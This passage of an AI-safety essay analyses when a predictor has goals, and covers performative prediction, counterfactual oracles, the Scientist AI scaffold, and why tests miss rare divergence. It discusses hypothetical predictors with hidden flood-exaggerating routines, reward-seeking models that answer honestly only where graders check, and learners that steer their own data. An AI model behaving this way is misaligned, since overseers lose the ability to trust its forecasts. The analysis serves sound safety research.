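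Colin McGinn (2023), in *Consciousness, Paralysis, and Functionalism*, argues that functionalists have the same problem as behaviourists. A paralysed person can be conscious without moving, so movement doesn't define consciousness. McGinn argues that a mental state could also be paralysed, with no effect on the rest of the mind, so such effects can't define it either. This is the closest philosophical case to Predictor 2, whose ranking affects neither the answers nor the rest of the program. But the argument seems to depend on consciousness. A pain that has lost all its effects may still feel a certain way, whereas when a preference in an unconscious program loses all its effects, only a sorted list remains, and nothing in how the program runs makes the top of the list, rather than the bottom, the preferred end.

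### Sensible answers without thought

In Block's own thought experiment, programmers record every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one side makes sense throughout. The number is enormous but finite. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin that way, picks one at random and types its next line. It searches again after each reply from the judge. The machine responds sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He concludes that two systems could be exactly alike in their actual and potential behaviour even though only one of them is intelligent, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

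A table of Predictor 3's answers likewise returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9 without maximising anything. So if Block is right, a system can give the same answers as Predictor 3 without sharing its goal.

Not everyone accepts the argument. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who would credit a robot with knowledge of a language if it behaved in the right ways, however different its internal mechanisms were. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a journal article replying to Block, contends that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Another objection is that nobody could build the machine. Even a table covering only strings of twenty word-pieces would need roughly 10^94 entries, more than the 10^80 or so atoms in the observable universe, so a real system has to compute most of its answers. But this objection does not apply to Predictor 1, which computes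 its answers and still has no goal inside.

Block also denies that his view is prejudiced against unfamiliar minds. He accepts that Martians who processed information very differently from people could be just as intelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour, such as looking up other people's sentences, don't count as intelligence. A functionalist can agree that the lookup table isn't intelligent, since its entries don't interact with one another as beliefs and desires do.

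### Dispositions that never show

A behaviourist could still say that an unused goal is a disposition that never gets the chance to show itself, just as a glass that nobody ever drops can be fragile. "Dispositions and Conditionals" (C. B. Martin, 1994) challenges the idea that a wire is live if and only if current would flow when a conductor touched it. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that detects an approaching conductor and makes a dead wire live at the moment of contact. Run in reverse, the device makes a live wire dead at the moment of contact, so the wire is live while untouched but never gives anyone a shock.

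Philosophers call a disposition *finkish* if it disappears when something would trigger it. A *masked* disposition stays in place while something else blocks its effect. For example, a glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone dropped it.

A goal that no query can trigger could be masked, as the fragility of a glass is masked by foam packing. Suppose a programmer adds a routine to Predictor 1 that exaggerates flood risks to keep the reservoir full, but the routine runs only on queries longer than the maximum length. No query in the family activates it, so every answer stays honest. The routine is still complete, and lifting the length limit would let it act, just as removing the foam would let the glass break. In a finkish version, the routine would stay in memory between queries but be erased whenever a query arrived.

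Predictor 2's ranking is different, because nothing is blocking it. To give it an effect, engineers would have to add a connection between the ranking and the answer and decide what that connection did. In the neural-network version, a weight of zero cancels the ranking's output. Changing the weight to 0.1 or −0.1 would make the ranking push answers in opposite directions. The current network has no tendency towards either, so the ranking is more like part of a goal than a goal that is being blocked.

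Block distinguishes dispositions from capacities. A disposition is roughly a list of conditionals of the form "given this input, that output". For a capacity, the conditionals also mention inner states, as in "given this inner state and this input, that output". A paralysed person has the capacity to speak sensibly but no disposition to do so. Block admits that it isn't clear which inner states the list may mention. If it may include "given that engineers have written the missing code", then Predictor 1 has the capacity to pursue any goal. For a goal to affect the answers, the masked routine needs one restriction lifted, Predictor 2's ranking needs a new connection, and Predictor 1 needs a new program. There is no sharp line between these changes, but a small change is more likely to happen by accident, for example during further training.

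### Definitions from AI research

Definitions from AI research lead to the same disagreements. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal search, so Predictor 3 is one. Predictor 2 is a borderline case. It ranks possible futures by an explicit standard, which is arguably a search, and the definition doesn't require that anything use the ranking. But they also define a *mesa-objective* as the criterion a trained optimiser uses to select between possible outputs, and Predictor 2's ranking doesn't select any outputs.

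Hubinger and colleagues contrast the mesa-objective with the *behavioural objective*, which is the objective that a perfect method for inferring goals from behaviour would recover. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, whose objective is to behave like a bottle cap. Their main concern is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they are unsure whether an internal search is necessary or sufficient for that.

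In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right would start going left if the cheese moved there and it had the chance to learn this. A rock of exactly the right size can block a pipe, but it isn't an agent in this sense because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

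To apply the test to the waterworks, suppose it reverses its rule so that a high flood estimate opens the spillway. Predictor 1 still answers 0.9, because opening the spillway would still flood the road. So do Predictors 2 and 3, and none of them is an agent with respect to the reservoir. If Predictor 4 answered 0.05 in order to get the spillway opened, it would switch to a high number once it had learned of the new rule. If its 0.05 were just a mistake, it would probably stay at 0.05. (The test is less useful where a forecast affects the event itself, since then a change in the forecast's effects can also change the honest answer.)

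Predictor 3 does adapt to a change in its score, since it answered 1, 0 and 1 under the simpler score of q or 1 − q. Whether this makes it an agent depends on whether we count the score as part of the world that its answers influence or as part of the program. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes the related criticism that Kenton and colleagues' method needs someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", but their paper leaves open what makes a variable a mechanism. The method finds an agent in the mouse example only when these labels are included, although the model is essentially the same without them.

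Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on whether we include the process that created it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner and the room gets colder. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. The same is true of many trained networks. If engineers had trained Predictor 1 on the simpler score, it would have learned to answer 1, 0 and 1. Consequence-invariant training limits this kind of adaptation, because the training signal doesn't depend on how the answers affect the town.

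MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse can run left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse always runs to the cheese, the goal predicts its choice with certainty, while a random guess gives it a probability of 0.5. The difference in log-probability is ln 1 − ln 0.5 = 0.69. For a mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time, it is

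0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

Suppose the only possible answers to the spillway query are 0.05, which lets the spillway open, and 0.9, which keeps it shut and the reservoir full. Predictors 1, 2 and 3 answer 0.9, so each scores 0.69 for the goal of a full reservoir, the maximum for a single choice between two options. Predictor 4 answers 0.05 and also scores 0.69, because the measure gives the same score for reliably getting the worst outcome as for reliably getting the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could distinguish the two. On the pump query, if nobody acts on the forecast, the answer can't affect the reservoir, so every predictor scores zero.

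MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence of goal-directedness, but warn that it depends heavily on which variables researchers choose to measure. A low score can mean that researchers didn't measure the right variable.

| Account | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Predictor 3 | Predictor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryle: dispositions to behave | only dispositions to answer honestly | same as Predictor 1 | same as Predictor 1 | a disposition to understate flood risk |
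| Dennett: usefulness for prediction | a goal adds nothing | same as Predictor 1 | same as Predictor 1 | a goal, if it predicts the wrong answers |
| Lewis: causal role | no goal | no goal, unless the same state drives behaviour in similar systems | a goal about its answers | depends on what caused the 0.05 |
| Fodor: representation with the right role | no goal | a representation without the role | a goal about its answers | depends on what caused the 0.05 |
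| Dretske: what works as a reward | no goal | no goal | a goal only if good scores reinforce what it does | depends on how it learned the 0.05 |
| Strawson: experience | no desire without experience | no desire without experience | no desire without experience | no desire without experience |
| Hubinger and colleagues: internal search | not an optimiser | borderline, with no mesa-objective | an optimiser | depends on its internal structure |
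| Kenton and colleagues: adaptation to different effects | not an agent | not an agent | an agent only if its score counts as part of the world | an agent if it would adapt to the reversed rule |
| MacDermott and colleagues: score for a full reservoir, spillway query | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69, or −0.69 with the sign |

Only the last row connects Predictor 2 with a full reservoir, and it would do so even if the program contained no ranking.

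### One answer, many goals

Dennett's packages of belief and desire face a problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied whether an AI system could work out what people want by watching what they do. They divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which specifies how good each action is, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question.

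Predictor 3's answer of 0.7 for the pump fits all of the following pairs. S is the expected log score.

| Goal | Planner | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| a high S | choose the answer with the highest S | 0.7 |
| a high −S | choose the answer with the lowest −S | 0.7 |
| 1 point for answering 0.7, otherwise 0 | choose the answer with the most points | 0.7 |
| none (0 points for every answer) | return the posterior | 0.7 |
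| an empty reservoir | ignore the goal and return the posterior | 0.7 |

S is highest at 0.7, so −S is lowest there. A program that maximises S therefore gives the same answer as one whose goal is −S and which always does as badly at it as possible. More queries wouldn't help tell the pairs apart, because they all fit every honest answer once the points in the third row are adjusted to each query. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's complete behaviour.

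A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a goal and its planner. Any such program must be about as long as a description of the behaviour, since the behaviour follows from it. But a description of the behaviour is nearly all that the pair without a goal needs, so that pair is among the simplest of all. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes very little extra code, so the opposite goal survives too. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any pair look simple.)

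One of the simplest explanations of human behaviour is that people want nothing, which is a serious problem when the aim is to learn what they want. The designers of a system like Scientist AI hope that this explanation is true of their system. But its simplicity is not evidence of which program is actually running.

An agent's beliefs add further ambiguity. Levine notes that if we already know an agent's goal, and the agent does well under many changes to its environment, we can infer from its behaviour the model of the world implicit in its choices. Without further assumptions, though, we can't infer both the goal and the model from behaviour. For example, a program might have every probability backwards, estimating 0.3 for the pump, 0.8 for the pressure and 0.1 for the flood. Its goal is to mislead people, so it reports one minus each estimate. It returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, the same answers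 as an honest program with the correct probabilities, and it matches that program on every other query too because the two faults always cancel.

An engineer who could read the code would resolve much of this. She could see whether a program compares candidate answers or returns the posterior directly, and she would find the backwards estimates. She would have less basis for deciding whether it maximises S or minimises −S, since programmers routinely write the same procedure either way.

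### What the verdict turns on

The accounts differ partly because people use the word "goal" for different purposes. If the purpose is to predict answers, all predictors that give the same answers are classified the same way. The posterior already predicts those answers, and knowing about Predictor 3's score or the backwards program's wish to mislead doesn't improve the prediction.

Explaining a program's answers requires knowing how it produces them. Predictor 3 returns 0.7 because 0.7 scores best, while Predictor 1 returns 0.7 because that is the posterior it computed. The backwards program's goal of misleading is part of the reason its answers are honest. Predictor 2's ranking accounts for some of its electricity use but does not help explain its answers.

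"Goal" can also describe what a system would do if someone altered it. Suppose an engineer notices the backwards program's wrong estimates and corrects them. The program now estimates 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9 but reports 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, so the waterworks would hear that opening the spillway has only a 10% chance of flooding the road. The same correction would not change Predictor 1, because its estimates were already right. Raising the limit on query length would be enough to make the routine that waits for very long queries produce its exaggerated warnings. Predictor 2's ranking would affect the answers only if something connected it to them, and the connection would determine whether it favoured a full reservoir or an empty one. So if "goal" is used in this sense, whether an unused goal counts depends on which alterations are likely, and a definition can't settle that.

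## Forecasts that change what they predict

A goal inside a predictor can affect a town only if something connects the two. The obvious connection is the predictor's forecasts, which people read and act on. A newspaper that forecasts a bank run can start one. A predictor might therefore get everything right and still push events in the direction that some goal favours.

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for forecasts with such effects. A forecast can also make itself wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a navigation app that names the fastest route, which then fills with drivers who followed the advice. In the 1950s, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon asked whether a published forecast about people could still be correct if those people read it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner begin their survey, *Performative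 Prediction* (2023), with those earlier results.

### A newspaper and a bank

Suppose a newspaper prints a forecast q of the chance that the local bank will suffer a run this week. If q is below 0.5, depositors stay fairly calm and the chance of a run is 0.1. If q is 0.5 or more, many of them panic and the chance is 0.9.

A forecast of 0.3 is wrong as soon as it appears, because it makes the chance 0.1. A *self-consistent forecast* is one that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Bengio and colleagues write the condition as

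q = Q(y | x, do(published forecast = q)).

The "do" means that someone sets the published number to q, which is different from learning that the number was q. A reader who sees 0.9 in the paper may suspect that its analysts know about hidden losses, which is a conclusion about the past. Setting the number to 0.9 can only affect what happens afterwards.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Self-consistent? | Expected log penalty (nats) |
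|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.325 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | no | 0.441 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | no | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | no | 0.441 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | yes | 0.325 |

Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both self-consistent, and each has an expected penalty of −(0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9) = 0.325. Accuracy is therefore no basis for choosing between them, but a preference could be. If a thousand towns had such a bank, printing 0.1 in every town would lead to about 100 runs and printing 0.9 would lead to about 900, and the forecasts would be well calibrated in both cases.

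Suppose instead that an alarming forecast prompts the central bank to lend the bank money, so the chance of a run is 0.1 if q is 0.5 or more, and 0.9 otherwise. No forecast is self-consistent, because the chance jumps from 0.9 to 0.1 when q reaches 0.5. The nearest is 0.5, which is off by 0.4. If the chance fell steadily, say as 0.9 − 0.8q, a forecast of 0.5 would be right. The results from the 1950s show more generally that at least one self-consistent forecast exists if the reaction is continuous.

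### Same numbers, same influence

Suppose two programs return the same answer to every query, but one also contains an unused goal that ranks possible futures. The newspaper prints the same number with either program, so the depositors react the same way. The ranking isn't printed, so the unused goal has no influence through published forecasts.

A goal that picks between 0.1 and 0.9 does change an answer. Suppose programs A and B both look for self-consistent forecasts, but A returns the one that leads to the fewest runs and B returns the one that leads to the most. Neither ever makes an error, but A answers 0.1 and B answers 0.9, so they are not same-answer predictors. The goal changed the answer without reducing accuracy, so a perfect record can't show that a goal changed nothing.

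A program can also choose between self-consistent forecasts without having a goal, and a tie-breaking rule that nobody thought about can do as much damage as a hostile goal. Program C always returns the lowest self-consistent forecast. If it is asked whether there will be a run, it answers 0.1, like A, and the bank is probably fine. If the question is instead whether the bank will get through the week without a run, A would answer 0.9, but C again answers 0.1 and starts a panic.

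The posterior is still unique here. It averages over whatever a question leaves out, and "Will there be a run?" leaves out what the newspaper will print. If the prior treats every published number between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the honest answer is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. That is correct for the open question, but printing it would set off the panic and make the chance 0.9. If the question specifies the published number, the honest answer is 0.1 for a printed 0.1 and 0.9 for a printed 0.9. Each of these answers is also unique, but they don't determine which number to print.

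### Scores that reward steering

When a forecast can affect the outcome, a predictor that picks its answers by expected score can go wrong even if only one self-consistent forecast exists. Most of the theory of scoring rules assumes that forecasts have no such effect. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes this assumption from a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which stipulates that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event.

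Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, dropped this assumption. They studied strictly proper scoring rules, such as the log score, under which an honest forecast scores best as long as it doesn't influence the outcome. They proved that for every such rule there are situations where only one forecast is self-consistent but a different forecast scores better. If the public's reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts at the edge of the range.

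Suppose, for example, that a forecast of q makes the true chance of a run 0.3 + 0.5q, and that the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a run, 0 for none). Only a forecast of 0.6 matches the chance it produces, and its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A forecast of 1 makes the true chance 0.8, and its expected penalty is 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. The forecaster therefore scores better by falsely forecasting that a run is certain, because that forecast makes the outcome easier to predict.

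Oesterheld and colleagues have a bank-run example of their own, in which the chance of a run is

q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the log score, the best forecast at the calm end is about 0.05, with a penalty of 0.30. The best forecast overall is about 0.97, which makes the chance of a run about 0.94 and has a penalty of only 0.25. A program designed only to get a good score would therefore bring down the bank, because in this case a run is easier to forecast than calm.

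Predictor 3 from the waterworks also maximises the log score, but it estimates the probability first and holds it fixed while it tries out answers, so it returns that estimate. A variant that re-estimated the probability for each candidate answer would print 0.97. The two have the same goal and give the same answers when forecasts don't affect what they predict, so whether using this goal is harmless depends on whether the search accounts for the forecast's own effects.

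Better scoring rules only partly solve the problem. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to the probability it produces, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the stakes under these rules vary exponentially from one probability to another, and when there are several self-consistent forecasts, the rules still favour the highest or the lowest. For three outcomes, no rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the probabilities it produces. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average distance between the two was 0.100, equivalent to an error of about seven percentage points in a two-outcome forecast. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation and, in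 a model with audits, constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it.

Oesterheld and colleagues see more promise in procedures that repeatedly choose a forecast while holding the reaction fixed. Suppose the newspaper in the first bank example prints 0.3, observes that runs happen 10% of the time, and retrains. It then prints 0.1 and stays there. If it had started at 0.7, it would have ended at 0.9. The starting point determines the final forecast, so the predictor needs no preference, although whoever sets the starting point could have one. In the reversed example, the forecast keeps alternating between 0.1 and 0.9 with each retraining.

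Calibration doesn't settle the choice either. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can satisfy a very demanding version of this condition and still have the worst possible expected loss when its predictions influence the outcomes. A loss function can also openly include a preference between outcomes. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that in performative prediction people use losses to encourage favourable outcomes as well as accuracy. Adding a penalty of 1 for every run would break the newspaper's tie, because the expected loss would be 0.425 for printing 0.1 and 1.225 for printing 0.9.

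### Learners that shift their own data

Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* tells a story about a machine that predicts everything from the weather to politics. It popularized among alignment researchers the question of whether a system trained only for accuracy would start to steer events. A later forum post, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, singles out two concerns from the story, self-fulfilling prophecies and a gradual push towards a more predictable world.

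Some experimental evidence exists, though it is old and comes from very small systems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "hidden" if some behaviour would improve a learner's performance but the learner acts as if it wouldn't. They studied which training methods keep such incentives hidden.

In one test, a program with only two adjustable numbers had to predict two random quantities. Both had an average of zero, so the right answer for each was 0. But a prediction above 0.5 for one quantity removed the randomness from the other at the next step. Such a prediction immediately added at least 0.25 to the squared error but made later errors smaller. Ordinary gradient descent almost never led the program to predict above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side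 by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often ended up predicting above 0.5.

Two numbers are too few to hold a plan or a ranking of futures. Selection by results produced the steering without anything most accounts call a goal. This is good support for consequence-invariant training, which forbids such selection. The answers also changed in this case, since the honest ones were 0 and 0.

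Selection among learners is not the only cause. In a second test, a learner played a game against its own past choices. It used a standard method called Q-learning, with no population of learners to select from, and was set to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, it still kept choosing the move whose reward came later. Its present and past choices were correlated, which distorted its estimates of what each move was worth. A predictor that learns from a fixed dataset avoids this particular problem because its own outputs don't generate the data.

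Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made the recommender predict clicks more accurately and change users' interests faster and further. They tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the two simple tests but failed in the recommender.

A predictor might also make self-fulfilling forecasts without being rewarded for them. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a predictor that has no detailed model of itself, only a rough outside view of what predictors are like. Believing that the announcements of very good predictors tend to come true could be enough to lead it to make such forecasts. The post offers this as a conjecture about how such a system might reason.

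### An oracle that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed removing the forecast's influence from the training signal. Their *counterfactual oracle* writes down its answer, and a random event then determines whether people read it. Usually they do, and the oracle receives no reward. Occasionally a machine keeps the answer secret, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Only unread answers can earn a reward, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

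Suppose the oracle puts the chance of a bank run this week at 0.2, which is correct if nobody sees the forecast. If the newspaper prints it, depositors stay calm and the chance falls to 0.1, so the forecast is wrong.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the network forecast 6 for a company that would have earned 6, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. With training, the network's error fell to zero on the forecasts nobody read, but not on the ones people read.

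The design has practical limits. Someone has to check the outcome in cases where the answer goes unread, so a question about a medical treatment is useful only if doctors try the treatment without having seen the answer. People also can't ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer stays secret, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. The safety argument also assumes an oracle whose goal is reward. An oracle that had somehow acquired a goal about the bank itself would have no reason to care that published answers earn no reward.

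### Leaving the choice to the scaffold

In Bengio and colleagues' proposal for Scientist AI, the Predictor answers only "what if" questions, such as how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper printed a forecast of 0.1. The scaffold then chooses what to release. Training must teach the Predictor to treat a published forecast as something that somebody sets, and no training signal may flow back through the forecast's effects. One suggestion is to stage small, harmless situations in which forecasts influence events and add the results to the training data.

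With this division, every question still has a unique posterior, and ambiguity arises only when the scaffold chooses a forecast. They require the scaffold to make every such choice by explicit, audited criteria. It may choose the self-consistent forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. If no self-consistent forecast exists, it can release the forecast with roughly the smallest gap.

Suppose the designers name a bank run as the harm, and the chance of one without any forecast is 0.2. Printing 0.9 would raise the log-odds of a run from −1.39 to 2.20, an increase of 3.58, while printing 0.1 would lower them. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 therefore blocks 0.9 and allows 0.1. This assumes that printing nothing is safe. If readers learned that the newspaper leaves out its forecast only when the news is bad, leaving it out could itself start a run. Bengio and colleagues agree that cases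 where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

The formal definitions differ on which forecast to release. In the definition of a release's added harm, the scaffold chooses an approximately self-consistent forecast, but the guarded Predictor is defined as releasing Q(y | x), the answer to the open question. For the bank, that answer was 0.5, the most misleading number in the table, so an engineer would have to implement the approximately self-consistent choice.

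The harm check also can't settle every tie. In an election, for example, forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 for the same candidate might each come true if published, with neither result being a harm that the designers named. The training objective doesn't separate the two forecasts, because both come from the same Predictor. Somebody has to write a rule for such cases, even if the rule is to publish nothing. Auditors can read that rule, unlike a preference encoded in a network's weights, but whoever writes it has some power over the election.

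The scaffold also depends on the accuracy of the answers it receives. If the Predictor falsely reported that printing 0.1 would make the chance of a run 0.3, 0.1 would no longer look self-consistent, and 0.9 would be the only candidate left. That false report is a wrong answer to a query in the family, so only a divergent predictor could steer the choice this way.

### Steering a random walk

The marker on a number line, used earlier to illustrate consequence-invariance, is an extreme case of this freedom. If the published probability of a move to the right is between 0.25 and 0.75, it becomes the true probability, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. A predictor could publish 0.75 whenever the marker is below 5 and 0.25 whenever it is above 5. All its forecasts would be correct, and a marker starting at 0 would take ten steps on average to reach 5.

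A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot steer towards 5. If it publishes 0.75 at position 3, it has to publish 0.25 at position −3, but steering towards 5 requires 0.75 at both positions.

But the condition doesn't rule out pulling the marker to 0 or, for the same reason, pushing it away from 0 on both sides. Bengio and colleagues add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the bounded query language can express them, but they don't analyse this.

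The result also depends on the prior. The example treats all possible published forecasts as equally likely beforehand. According to a footnote, if the prior instead put all its probability on one self-consistent set of forecasts, the posterior would be that same set, and those forecasts would count as invariant. Forecasts that draw the marker to 5 would count as invariant too if the prior put all its probability on them. An honest posterior therefore protects against this kind of steering only if the prior is neutral about what the system will publish.

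In a second example, the positions form a ring, like the hours on a clock. After deployment, a random turn sets the marker's starting position, with every position equally likely. An invariant Predictor can't distinguish one turn from another, so it can't drive the marker to any particular position. This symmetry involves only the random turn, so it doesn't depend on what the prior implies about published forecasts.

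The toy bank also has a mirror symmetry, except when the forecast is exactly 0.5. Swapping "run" with "no run" and q with 1 − q leaves the model unchanged, so an invariant Predictor has to answer 0.5 to the open question, as the earlier average did. A real bank run has no such mirror image, because it leads to business closures and court cases that a week without a run doesn't. Bengio and colleagues say that, except in simple cases, a valid swap has to preserve the logic of the entire world, so it can't just exchange a statement with its negation. For a real bank, the symmetry probably offers little protection, and safety depends on honest answers to the "what if" questions and on the rule in the scaffold.

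## Goals that change some answer, and why tests miss them

Predictor 4 passes any test that leaves out the spillway query. The engineers could ask all three queries here, but a real query family has too many to ask. So a goal can seem to change no answer only because nobody has asked the queries whose answers it changes.

### How many questions are enough

Let p be the fraction of queries on which a predictor diverges from the honest answers. One randomly drawn query misses the divergence with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong answer, a tester needs

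(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the tester needs about 3/p queries.

| Divergent fraction p | Random tests needed | Time at 1,000 tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| one in a hundred | 300 | under a second |
| one in a million | 3 million | 50 minutes |
| one in a billion | 3 billion | 35 days |
| one in a trillion | 3 trillion | 95 years |

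A tester could run three billion automated queries, though it would take a lot of resources. Checking the answers is harder, because the tester has to recognise a wrong one. If Predictor 4 gives a flood a probability of 0.05 and the road then floods, that outcome is 18 times as likely under the honest answer of 0.9 as under 0.05. But if a goal only changes the answer for the pump from 0.7 to 0.75, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is 0.0064 nats, and the engineers would typically have to open about 470 such pumps before the results favoured 0.7 by 20 to 1.

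The formula also holds only if the test queries resemble the ones that matter. If a predictor diverges only on queries that the tester's method never produces, p is zero for that tester, and no number of tests will reveal the divergence. This can happen by accident, for example if engineers write all their test questions in summer and never mention a frozen pump. It can also happen because the predictor's goal concerns the test itself. OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking predictor could answer honestly wherever graders can check it and differently elsewhere. OpenAI's definition covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other objective.

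Even representative tests usually include far fewer queries than the system will answer once deployed. If a million random tests produce no wrong answers, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, a billion deployed queries could still produce up to about 3,000 wrong answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to show up in a test. For each test query, they estimate the probability that it produces a given unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. But the method needs some test queries that come close to producing the behaviour, so it can't forecast the failure of a predictor that is exactly honest on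 all but one query in a billion.

### Equal scores, different rules

Machine learning researchers ran into this problem well before anyone audited models for goals. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

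McCoy and colleagues then gave the copies a harder test, designed so that shortcuts would fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all its words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, because a doctor can visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor. On such swaps, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so most copies were relying on something like the shortcut. The copies also disagreed on the ordinary test, despite their near-equal scores. On average, two copies gave different labels to about 7% of its examples.

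The copies seem to have learned different rules, rather than one rule with varying noise. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that used syntax with some success and another that treated a sentence more like a bag of words. It also cites a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of low error separated by higher error.

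D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found the same pattern in several other fields in the underspecification study mentioned earlier (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020; journal version 2022). They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On ordinary photographs, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

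Their medical example is closer to the predictors discussed here, because it concerns probabilities. Ten networks learned to estimate the chance of diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs taken with four types of camera. D'Amour and colleagues compared two of these networks and found that their calibration was nearly identical on all four types but clearly different on a fifth, which was not used in training. A clinic that tested both networks only on the first four types would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

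Some of the variation between training runs, however, is luck with the particular test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar examples, so most of the apparent differences between runs came from the choice of test examples. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences between runs.

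Larger models may also come to agree with one another as training continues. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between language models trained from different seeds. The models first became more alike, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again. This second convergence was faster in larger models and never happened in the smallest. But agreement was weaker on rare words than on common ones, so scale seems to help least where tests have the fewest examples.

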